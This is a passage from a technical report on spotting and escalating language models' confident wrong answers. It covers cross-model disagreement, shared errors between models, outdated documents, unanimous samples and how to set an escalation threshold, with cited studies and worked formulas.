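| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Second model answers too, and software compares | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The first two methods need only one reading pass. The third needs the second model to write a full answer. Semantic entropy needs ten answers from the first model and another model to group them. Comparing two written answers had the highest AUROC on three of the four tests and nearly matched semantic entropy on the fourth. The gap was largest in maths, where a wrong calculation can look plausible token by token.

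For short answers, generating a second answer takes little extra computation, so the staff assistant could usually ask the second model the question. A reading pass makes more sense when answers are long and the organisation wants to check all of them. However, it may penalise "five weeks" if the second model would have answered "25 days", a problem that comparing answers by meaning avoids.

Having a second model read the answer can also fail badly when that model has no real accuracy advantage over the first. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B differed by only one percentage point in accuracy on trivia questions. When Qwen read Mistral's answers, the cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, while the entropy of Mistral's own token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.85.

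### Fixing the answers that score badly

A disagreement score can detect wrong answers without helping to correct them. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) tested a small model on reworded versions of the same prompt. Agreement between its answers ranked right ones above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.99. When agreement was low, the system replaced the answer with a new sample. It made 4.3 times as many model calls as a system that answered once, but every task ended with the same result under both.

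Sethi gives a formula for the change in accuracy. If the system replaces a share *g* of its answers, a share *e* of those were wrong, the replacement corrects a share *r* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *h* of the right ones, then

$$\text{change in accuracy}=g\,\bigl[\,e\,r-(1-e)\,h\,\bigr].$$

Suppose the staff assistant flags 200 of 1,000 answers, and 60 of those 200 are wrong. If replacing each flagged answer with a new sample corrects 20% of the wrong ones and spoils 10% of the right ones, it corrects 12 answers and spoils 14. An expert who is right 98% of the time would correct about 59 and spoil about 3.

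Passing flagged questions to a larger model can fail to improve accuracy for the same reason. Ding tested a system that sent low-agreement questions from a cheaper model to a more expensive one. Its best accuracy was 36%, compared with 40% for using gpt-4.1-mini on every question, because gpt-4.1 was no more accurate than gpt-4.1-mini on these tests. Self-agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling, where it cut the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without increasing errors. Before escalating to a larger model instead of a person, an organisation should check on labelled examples that the larger model does better on the questions the score flags.

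## How often do different models make the same mistake?

Disagreement can't flag a wrong answer that both models give. The benefit of a second model therefore depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first, as well as on its accuracy.

### Two models judging one claim

The simplest case is two models that each judge whether a claim is true. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term false agreement for cases where both accept a claim that is false. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and FA the share that both accept. If their errors are independent, FA is simply $p_1p_2$. Otherwise it also depends on the correlation ρ between their errors, which is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations:

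$$\rho=\frac{\text{FA}-p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}.$$

Rearranging gives the false-agreement rate:

$$\text{FA}=p_1p_2+\rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims about company policy and a better one accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept 0.5% of false claims. Each 0.1 of correlation between their errors adds about 0.65 percentage points to that rate. The last column below shows the share of the better model's errors that the weaker model catches by rejecting the claim, which is $1-\text{FA}/p_2$.

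| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | Better model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 | 5% | 0% |

The models can't both accept more than 5% of the false claims, because the better one accepts only 5%. With these error rates, the correlation between their errors can't exceed 0.69. Even a correlation of 0.3 makes false agreement five times as common as it would be with independent errors.

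### Shared errors in fifteen open models

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement among 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They tested the models on claims about simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one statement follows from another, and the sentiment of film reviews. They obtained each model's verdict in two ways. They asked the model if the claim was true and recorded the probability it gave to "Yes". They also used a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled claims to predict a claim's truth from the model's internal activity.

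When asked directly, the models answered yes too readily, and both models in the average pair accepted 30.2% of false claims. Adjusting the threshold so that the models answered yes only as often as the probes did lowered this to 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the probes. The probes did better because each one was more accurate; their errors were at least as correlated as those of the direct answers (0.28 compared with 0.25). On average, disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the better one's errors.

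These models gave their verdicts without reasoning first, so models that reason might share more or fewer errors. They also judged ready-made claims, whereas a staff assistant would need one model to check text that another has written. Gorbett and colleagues think errors may be more correlated in that case.

### What unlabelled claims can reveal

Measuring how often two models accept the same false claim normally requires knowing which claims are false, but contradictions give a lower limit without that knowledge. Each model judges a claim and its opposite, such as "staff may carry over more than five days of leave" and "staff may not carry over more than five days of leave". Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they share an error, whichever claim is false.

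Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. Anyone can count those 6 without labels, so the false-agreement rate must be at least 6%. In the other 4, both models reject the true claim. Without labels, this looks the same as two models agreeing on the truth. An outdated handbook would produce this second pattern, so the check would miss the error.

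Contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of false agreements among direct answers, depending on the dataset, after the bias towards "yes" was removed. For probes, the range was 5% to 77%. An organisation would care more about the share of jointly accepted claims that are false. On passages, inferences and reviews, that share was 8% to 37% for the direct answers of a typical pair of models, and contradictions alone established lower limits of 2% to 11% on it. Gorbett and colleagues show that unlabelled verdicts can't set an upper limit below 100%. The lower limit fails if someone writes a pair of claims badly, so that both are true or both are false.

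The same study trained a classifier on the internal activity of both models to detect false claims that two probes had both accepted. When the classifier was trained on labelled claims from the dataset it was tested on, its AUROC was 0.82 for one type of probe and 0.73 for another. On datasets left out of its training, it fell to 0.64 and 0.66. A simpler score, based on how close the less certain probe was to its cut-off, did better on new data, with AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.77. This score needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. Among the 10% of agreed claims that were most doubtful by this score, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all agreed claims.

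The classifier worked no better when it read both models' internal activity than when it read only one model's. It seems to have picked up signs that an individual model was unsure, and these signs are still present when a second model agrees. Using them requires access to a model's internal activity, which companies that rent out models generally don't provide.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

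In a pool of more than two models, the co-failure rate is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. It limits the accuracy of any system that votes or picks one model's answer, because such a system can't be right when all the answers are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured it on a pool of up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

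| Test | Questions all models got wrong | Co-failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (67 models) | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0%–8.1% |
| Competitive programming (18 models) | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6%–17.6% |
| GPQA, multiple choice (52 models) | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0%–3% |
| GPQA, free response | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2%–22.0% |

The two GPQA results differ because of the question format. When the same 79 questions had answer options, the models never all missed the same question. With four options and many models, at least one usually guesses right. Ten models choosing at random would all miss a given question only 5.6% of the time. The free-response figure is more relevant to the staff assistant.

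The MATH-500 figure is probably too high. In Liu's jury study, twelve samples from a single model, Qwen3-235B, included a right answer to 98.6% of the 500 problems, leaving 7 unsolved. Qwen3-235B must therefore have solved at least 10 of Chen's 17 problems in that study. The most likely explanation is a difference in grading. If a grader can't recognise a correct answer, or the answer key is wrong, every model fails the question.

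Researchers often describe a pool of models by the average correlation between pairs, but this average doesn't determine the co-failure rate when the pool has three or more models. Here are two ways three models might perform on 100 questions.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 0 | 2 |
| Exactly two wrong | 6 (2 for each pair) | 0 |
| Exactly one wrong | 18 (6 for each model) | 24 (8 for each model) |
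| All three right | 76 | 74 |

In both cases, each model gets 10 questions wrong and each pair of models is wrong together on 2, so the error rates and pairwise correlations (0.11) are the same. But the co-failure rate is 0% in case A and 2% in case B.

Chen also used a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model, to predict the co-failure rate on MATH-500 from the pairwise correlations. It predicted 2.3%, less than half the measured 5.2%. The proposed explanation is that some questions are too hard for all the models. Suppose 2% of questions are like this, and each model independently gets 10% of the rest wrong. Two models are then both wrong on 3% of questions and five models are all wrong on 2%, and adding more models can't lower the rate below that. Grading errors have the same effect as very hard questions, so they may explain part of the gap.

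### When the wrong answers match

Co-failure is less harmful to an escalation rule than to a vote. If three models give carry-over limits of five, seven and fifteen days when the limit is ten, all of them are wrong, but their disagreement sends the question to an expert. Only matching wrong answers escape. For two models,

$$\text{undetected errors}=\text{share both get wrong}\times\text{share of those where the answers match}.$$

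When two models are both wrong about a true-or-false claim, their answers always match, because there is only one way to be wrong. On other questions, their wrong answers can match much less often. If both models are wrong on 2.5% of questions and their wrong answers match 60% of the time, comparing their answers will miss an error on 1.5% of questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Picking among the three wrong options at random would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

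Newer models show the same tendency in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without web access. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper doesn't compare this figure with chance, which would produce some matches among three wrong options. A majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3% right, less than the 90.5% Gemini 3.1 Pro got alone.

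Only 5 of the 305 questions were missed by every model, and some of the hardest questions would be hard for a staff assistant for the same reasons. Two of the ten hardest referred to a resolution that the prompt didn't include. Another depended on a 2024 court ruling that the models had probably not seen in training, and only one model answered it correctly. Adding more models doesn't help when all of them lack the same document.

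Models can also share a habit of answering when they should hold back. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic why pupils had made mistakes in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring sessions. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the labels that two human raters had settled on. The three models' majority answer scored 0.57 against the human labels, no better than the best single model.

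The raters judged that 21 of the excerpts contained too little information for a diagnosis, but each model labelled only 9 or 10 that way. In one excerpt, the recording cut off before the pupil finished the calculation, and all three models still diagnosed a gap in the pupil's understanding. The human labels are also uncertain, since the two raters' agreement was only 0.59 before they discussed their differences. Still, an escalation rule based on cross-model disagreement would have missed many of these diagnoses.

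Also checking each model's self-agreement may not catch shared mistakes. Ding compared gpt-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions, 6 of which all four got wrong. When gpt-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both usually repeated it in further samples. Self-agreement in these cases averaged about 85% for gpt-4.1 and 78% for Claude, based on about a dozen questions.

### Where agreement works well

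Liu's jury study has the most favourable results. Four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each answered every question once. The table shows what would happen if the system escalated every question on which they disagreed.

| Test | Answer rate | Right when unanimous | Unanimous and wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition maths) | 27% | 100% | 0% |
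| MATH-500 | 85% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 53% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
| GPQA | 13% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 48% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

MATH-500 is the strongest evidence here. The models agreed on 425 problems and were wrong on about 2 of them, so at $100 per error the expected loss on an accepted answer is about 50 cents. The AIME result is weaker evidence because the models agreed on only 16 of the 60 problems. All 16 answers were right, but the true error rate could still be as high as 17%.

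On GPQA, the models rarely gave the same wrong answer, but such errors were common among the answers that the system would accept. The models agreed on only 26 of the 198 questions, and the grader marked 6 of those answers as wrong. Liu examined all six. In two, the models' answer was right but in a format the grader didn't recognise. In a third, the models gave an energy per mole where the answer key had the same quantity per gram, which is arguably not a scientific mistake. The others were clearer errors, such as linking an absorption line to the best-known hydrogen line. Without the two formatting cases, 4 of the 26 accepted answers were wrong, or 15%. At $5 per review, experts should check even the unanimous answers.

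The MMLU-Pro figure is less reliable. The panel's most common answer was right 46% of the time, but Chen measured 85% accuracy on the same benchmark for Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four models. Liu therefore probably marked many right answers as wrong, which would inflate the 14.3%.

Liu also gives a formula for how often a whole panel agrees on a wrong answer. Let *a* be the models' average accuracy, ρ the correlation between their errors, and *s* the chance that a model that is wrong gives the most popular wrong answer. For *M* models,

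$$\Pr(\text{unanimous and wrong})=s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j},\qquad k=\frac1\rho-1.$$

The product is the chance that every model is wrong. For two equally accurate models, it is the same as the false-agreement formula. If each model is 90% accurate, ρ is 0.3 and *s* is 0.6, then two models are both wrong on 3.7% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 1.3%. Four models are all wrong on 1.2% and give the same wrong answer on 0.15%.

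That sharp drop depends on models having a fair chance of giving different answers when they are wrong. If they all read the same outdated handbook, *s* is close to 1, and nearly all of the 1.2% goes undetected. The formula also uses the same *s* for every question. It predicted a rate of 2.3% on GPQA, near the measured 3.0%, but 0.5% on OlympiadBench, where the measured rate was 4.0%. A more detailed version that allows for several popular wrong answers came closer on OlympiadBench, predicting 2.2%.

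### Does mixing model families help?

Builders often choose a second model from a different company, hoping it will make different mistakes. Three of the studies compared error correlations within and across model families. Gorbett and colleagues used true-or-false claims, Chen used a mix of easier benchmarks and the harder MMLU-Pro, and Liu used five benchmarks in maths and science.

| Test | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families |
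|---|---|---|
| True-or-false claims, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| True-or-false claims, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Mix of easier benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Maths and science benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The correlation was slightly lower across families every time. In Liu's study, switching from repeated samples of one model to different models of the same family lowered the correlation more, from 0.68 to 0.52.

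Lower correlation had little effect on false agreement. With the first type of probe, the rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With the second, it was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). The formula helps explain this, because false agreement also depends on each model's error rate. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. False agreement for individual pairs in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the particular pair and dataset mattered far more than whether the models came from the same family.

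Other similarities can matter as much as belonging to the same model family. Kim and colleagues found that wrong answers matched more often when models came from the same company, shared an architecture or were more accurate. On Helm, coming from the same company raised the match rate by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Manrique and colleagues found that models of similar ability tended to give the same answers. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

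A more accurate second model is usually the better choice because it makes fewer mistakes. But its remaining mistakes are more likely to match those of another strong model, so as models improve, disagreement between them may expose a smaller share of their errors.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to choose diverse models without labels. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could compress two models' answers together, adjusting for length and the mix of characters. The combined file is smaller when the answers share patterns of wording and structure. Pairs with less in common by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten other benchmarks, but the relationship was weak, with an average correlation of −0.22 after accounting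 for ability and similarity of meaning.

They then used the measure to choose diverse groups of five models and compared them with other groups of similar ability. When the system answered only if at least three of the five models agreed, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 12.7, and slightly more right ones (72.4 instead of 71.6). When it required four to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered. With a rule that strict, an organisation using a diverse group would therefore send more questions to its experts without making the accepted answers safer.

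## Which confident errors pass both checks?

An organisation can use both checks, so the staff assistant escalates an answer if the documents look insufficient or the sampled answers disagree. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 answers are wrong, and each check alone catches 60 of them. If the checks fail independently, the second catches 60% of the 40 errors the first misses, and the remaining 16 reach employees.

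Now suppose that neither check can detect 30 of the 100 errors, because the documents support the wrong answer and every sample repeats it. Each check must then catch 60 of the other 70. If the checks fail independently on those 70, each misses one in seven, and both miss 70 × 1/7 × 1/7, or about 1.4. Including the 30 undetectable errors, about 31 get past both checks. At $100 per error, the loss is about $3,100 instead of $1,600. A third check that also can't detect those 30 errors could save at most $140.

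If the experts read only escalated answers, nobody would notice the difference. They would find about 69 errors, 51 of them flagged by both checks. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two overlapping counts by multiplying the counts and dividing by the overlap. Here that gives 60 × 60 / 51.4, or about 70 errors, so the organisation would conclude that it had missed only one. To find the other 30, someone has to check a random sample of the answers that went out.

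### Something false learned in training

A model can learn a misconception from its training data and repeat it. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, tested this with synthetic training data that contained false statements. Confident errors became more common when a larger share of the statements was false, and also when the false statements were consistent with each other. When asked to reconsider such errors, the models tended to repeat them.

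Xu and colleagues counted an error as highly confident if its score was above the average for right answers on the same dataset. This is a strict test, because many right answers also score below that average. Even so, when the score combined token probabilities, self-agreement and P(True), 13% to 23% of trivia errors counted as highly confident, depending on the model. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model made fewer errors than its 8-billion one (17% of questions compared with 29%), but a larger share of them were highly confident. Highly confident errors therefore made up a similar share of all questions for both models, 4.1% for the larger and 3.9% for the smaller.

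Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found a similar pattern for errors that a model repeated in all fifteen samples, which semantic entropy misses. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more.

A second model can catch many of these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Earlier studies found much higher match rates between models, but they covered only questions that both models got wrong, and here the larger model probably got many right. Tan and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the models' internal activity. Adding the second model's activity raised the AUROC for repeated errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88 on question sets left out of the training.

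The errors that remain are those that several models have learned. *JuryProbe* (2026) gives examples in which three judge models all accepted a slightly altered fact, such as a release date of 14 July 2013 for the film *Pacific Rim*. All three rejected the claim when given a reference with the correct date, 12 July. In the jury study, Liu traced the panel's genuine shared errors in science to conventions or rules of thumb that all four models had applied.

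### Documents that used to be right

The outdated handbook is an example of a common problem. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 real cases in which official guidance, law, software or platform rules had changed. They took questions that a model answered correctly without documents and gave it one outdated document. Even without an instruction to trust the document, Llama then got 30% of these questions wrong and Qwen 37%. When instructed to follow the document, they got 66% and 75% wrong. One outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

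Such errors, like the handbook's "five days", will usually pass both checks, and relying on stated confidence can make them harder to catch. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 expressed more confidence in wrong answers as the share of misleading documents rose.

Comparing the answer with one the model gives without documents would expose many of the medical errors, but not errors about a company's own rules. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test built on company documents, includes questions whose answers have changed, and warns that a system will report the old information as fact if it retrieves only the old document.

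Putting dates on documents has limited benefit. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document with two current dates, one before the rule changed and one after. Changing the current date altered few answers. But once the prompt stated when the document had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47. A search ranking that favoured newer documents was much less effective, reducing these errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points.

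Marking the handbook page "valid until 31 March" would therefore probably prevent most wrong answers about carrying over leave. But somebody has to add the date, and a company that remembers to do that would probably also remember to replace the page.

### A detail that every sample overlooks

Suppose an employee mentions being on probation and asks how much notice to give. The handbook page lists both notice periods, so the context is sufficient. But if the model ignores the probation and gives the standard period, it may do so in all ten samples.

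*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a patient who develops pneumonia after a week in hospital following a stroke. All eight samples from a model gave the cause as *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital. None accounted for the week in hospital, which made *Staphylococcus aureus* the expected answer.

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that whether agreement can reveal a misreading depends on how many different wrong answers the misreading produces. If the wrong samples always split evenly between two answers, neither can reach more than half of all samples, so agreement above 50% proves that the majority is right. If they always split evenly among three, agreement above a third is enough. If they all give the same wrong answer, no level of agreement proves that the majority is right. On real questions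 where the most common answer was wrong, the typical split corresponded to a threshold of 67% to 75%, depending on the model. About half of those questions had a more concentrated split and would need a higher threshold.

Presenting a question differently doesn't always reveal a confident error. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented language models with each multiple-choice question eight times, with the options in different orders. When a model chose the same answer all eight times, that answer was wrong for 17.8% to 21.5% of questions, depending on the model.

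Recent models also make mistakes when they have all the documents they need. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Fable 5, a folder containing only the invented financial documents needed to answer each question. They got 11% to 17% of the questions wrong. All six were right every time on questions that needed two linked look-ups, but their accuracy ranged from 55% to 86% on those that needed five. The test had only 41 questions, two of them faulty, and some of the paper's conclusions depend on how the answers were graded. Most questions to the staff assistant need only one or two look-ups, so it should make fewer of these mistakes.

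### Errors on questions the model can answer

Models also give confident wrong answers to questions they answer correctly under another prompt. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) measured this using trivia and real search queries.

The researchers first identified which questions a model could reliably answer. They asked each question six times, once taking the model's most likely answer and five times with some randomness, and counted it as known only if all six answers exactly matched the reference. They then asked the known questions again with a different introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project, and in the other, a student called Bob only needs to pass a test.

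Finally, they measured how certain the model was of each answer. They used three measures: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy over ten samples. For each measure, they chose the threshold that made the fewest mistakes in separating right answers from wrong ones:

$$T^*=\arg\min_t\bigl[\text{wrong answers more certain than }t+\text{right answers less certain than }t\bigr].$$

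The threshold was set using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, because the natural mix, with far more right answers, gave a lower threshold that would have counted more errors as certain. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still above the threshold. For example, one model correctly named Scholastic as the publisher of a Harry Potter book, but in the child's version it answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99.

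Some of these errors may be correct answers that were marked wrong. In one of the six published examples, a model was marked wrong for naming Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*, a role she did play in the 2018 series. In the follow-up paper *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) checked 40 randomly chosen errors by hand and found only one that was essentially correct. But correct answers marked wrong are probably more common among the confident errors, which they didn't check separately.

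The follow-up also used more ordinary prompts, including plain instructions to be accurate. Across all prompts, models gave wrong answers to 4% to 14% of the questions they knew. Under the most realistic prompts, 9% to 43% of these errors were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. Measured by token probability, Mistral's confident errors came to about 0.9% of the trivia questions and 3.6% of the search queries it knew. At $100 per error, that is an expected loss of $0.90 to $3.60 per known question, less than the $5 cost of a review.

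The researchers tested whether the "known" label was meaningful by shifting the models' internal activity in the direction associated with right answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the trivia errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the models had never answered correctly.

A second model should catch many of these errors. When two models both knew the answers, their errors overlapped by only 9% to 16% (the share of questions missed by either model that both missed). Rewording the question for the same model is less reliable, because confident errors tend to recur. On the search queries, Mistral's confident errors under two kinds of prompt overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for errors chosen at random.

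### Models that say "I don't know"

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sorted errors by whether rewording, changing the instructions or changing the sampling settings produced the right answer. If any of these changes did, they called the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from an old experiment in which people were asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They answered "two", though they knew it was Noah. If none of the changes produced the right answer and the model's answers contained no expression of doubt, they called the error a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues use that word for almost the opposite, errors that change from sample to sample.

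One right answer is weak evidence of knowledge. For a typical semantic illusion, only 13% to 17% of the rewordings produced the right answer, so some of those right answers may be lucky guesses. Simhi and colleagues used a much stricter test, which required six right answers out of six.

In tests of two models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, 62% of errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations, and 2% were answers in which the model expressed doubt. When the researchers told the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% of errors and answers expressing doubt rose to 32%. Kim, Gal and colleagues argue that as models become more willing to say "I don't know", most of their remaining errors will be confident.

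Seven detection methods based on uncertainty missed 34% of the confabulations counted without the instruction and 50% of those that remained with it, although the rates varied widely between methods. The methods used only the original questions in both cases, so the miss rate rose because the instruction removed the errors they were better at catching. An organisation that adds this instruction and an uncertainty score should therefore expect the two to catch many of the same errors.

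Most of this evidence comes from small models, but larger ones can be overconfident too. In Liu and colleagues' hallucination tests, the two GPT-6 models were clearly more overconfident than the others.

### Eight samples that agree at once

*Unanimously Wrong* examines what can be done when all the samples agree. Its main tests use Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, in an existing system for answering medical questions. The system samples eight answers, each with written reasons. If they differ, it searches medical texts for evidence on the point in dispute and samples eight more, for up to eight rounds or until all the answers match. Here is how often all eight answers matched in the first round, before any search.

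| Question set | All eight agreed at once | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exams) | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedQA, 100 of 746 unanimous answers were wrong. In emergency medicine the share was 26%, based on only 42 questions. On the expert-level set, where the model did little better than guessing overall, unanimity did not indicate that an answer was right.

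Agreement reached in later rounds was even less reliable. When the samples first agreed in round four, 58% of the answers were wrong. The system stops as soon as the samples agree, so the final vote is nearly always unanimous and barely separates right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.512 on MedQA. The share of samples that agreed in the first round had an AUROC of 0.677.

*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) found the same problem when models consulted each other on medical questions. Agreement detected wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.69 before the consultation, but only 0.54 to 0.57 afterwards. A system that lets models confer should therefore record their first answers and base escalation on those.

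### Do the reasons agree?

When the first vote is unanimous, Wang and colleagues look for disagreement in the reasons. Their software extracts the concluding claim from each of the eight explanations. Another model then estimates $e_{ij}$, the probability that claim *j* follows from claim *i*. The score takes the weaker direction for each pair of claims and averages over all 28 pairs:

$$\text{coherence}=\frac{1}{28}\sum_{i<j}\min(e_{ij},e_{ji}).$$

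If every claim follows from every other with probability 0.9, the score is 0.9. If the claims form two unrelated groups of four, only 12 of the 28 pairs support each other, and the score falls to 0.39.

Wang and colleagues expect explanations for a shared misconception to vary, because there is no true explanation for them to converge on. In the pneumonia example, however, all eight explanations relied on the same assumption about where the patient had caught the infection. When a misconception is widely repeated, its explanation may well be too. On the unanimous MedQA answers, coherence had an AUROC of only 0.587.

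### Does the answer survive counter-evidence?

In the other check, the model writes two to four search queries for evidence against its own answer. The system retrieves up to eight passages, shows them to the model with an instruction to change its answer only if the evidence justifies it, and samples eight new answers. The score is the share of samples that keep the original answer. In the pneumonia example, one query was about common causes of hospital-acquired pneumonia in stroke patients, and all eight new answers were correct.

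Wang and colleagues counted a unanimous answer as flipped when the new majority no longer supported it. Across three question sets, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers flipped, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. Control tests on MedQA show that the content of the passages caused this difference.

| What the model received | Wrong answers flipped | Right answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-evidence and an instruction to challenge the answer | 14.0% | 4.2% |
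| Counter-evidence and a neutral instruction | 12.0% | 3.6% |
| Unrelated passages and an instruction to challenge the answer | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Only the instruction to challenge the answer | 0% | 0% |

On MedQA, only 14 of the 100 wrong answers flipped, along with about 27 of the 646 right ones. Escalating all 41 would cost $205 at $5 per review and save $1,400 at $100 per error. But 86 errors would remain among the other 705 answers, lowering the error rate only from 13.4% to 12.2%. At these costs, experts should review those answers too. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answers much more often, flipping 54% of its wrong unanimous answers but also up to 28% of its right ones.

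A finer score does somewhat better than counting flips. Within the unanimous MedQA answers, the share of samples that kept the answer had an AUROC of 0.642, and combining it with coherence raised this to 0.685. The model's token probabilities, which the system already produces, scored 0.680 on the same answers, and combining all three gave 0.730. When Wang and colleagues used the two-part score to accept about 55% of the unanimous answers, with thresholds set on labelled questions, 9.0% of the accepted answers were wrong. This improves on 13.4% but is still too high for an organisation whose threshold is 5%.

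The paper's headline AUROC of 0.696 covers all MedQA questions, including those where the samples disagreed at first. It comes from a model that combines 34 measurements of how the agreement formed. First-round agreement alone scored 0.677, so the other measurements added about 0.02. Comparing 0.696 with the final vote's 0.512 makes the gain look much larger than it is. Even 0.696 is just below the range that Yona and colleagues found typical.

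The counter-evidence check also added a median of 114 seconds per unanimous question, on top of the 72 seconds the system needed to answer. All the tests used multiple-choice questions and models with 8 billion parameters, so larger models might react differently to the evidence.

Counter-evidence can only help if the search can find it. If the company announced the new carry-over limit in a memo that the assistant can search, a query for recent changes to the limit might find the memo and correct "five days". If the memo was never uploaded, the search will find nothing to contradict the handbook, and all eight new answers will probably still be "five days".

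## How is an escalation threshold set on local data?

An organisation sets its threshold on local data, meaning labelled cases from the work the system will handle. For the staff assistant, it runs the assistant on a random sample of recent questions and has experts mark each answer right or wrong. It then counts the errors among the answers each candidate threshold would accept, and keeps the threshold that accepts the most answers while meeting a target error rate.

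The experts have to check whether answers are true, not just whether they match the assistant's documents. If they look up the carry-over limit in the outdated handbook, they will mark "five days" as right, and no later step can correct that mistake.

### Testing one threshold

Suppose the sample contains 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the target is an error rate of at most 5% among accepted answers. One threshold accepts 800 answers, of which 40 are wrong. That is exactly 5% in the sample, but the true rate is about as likely to be above 5% as below it.

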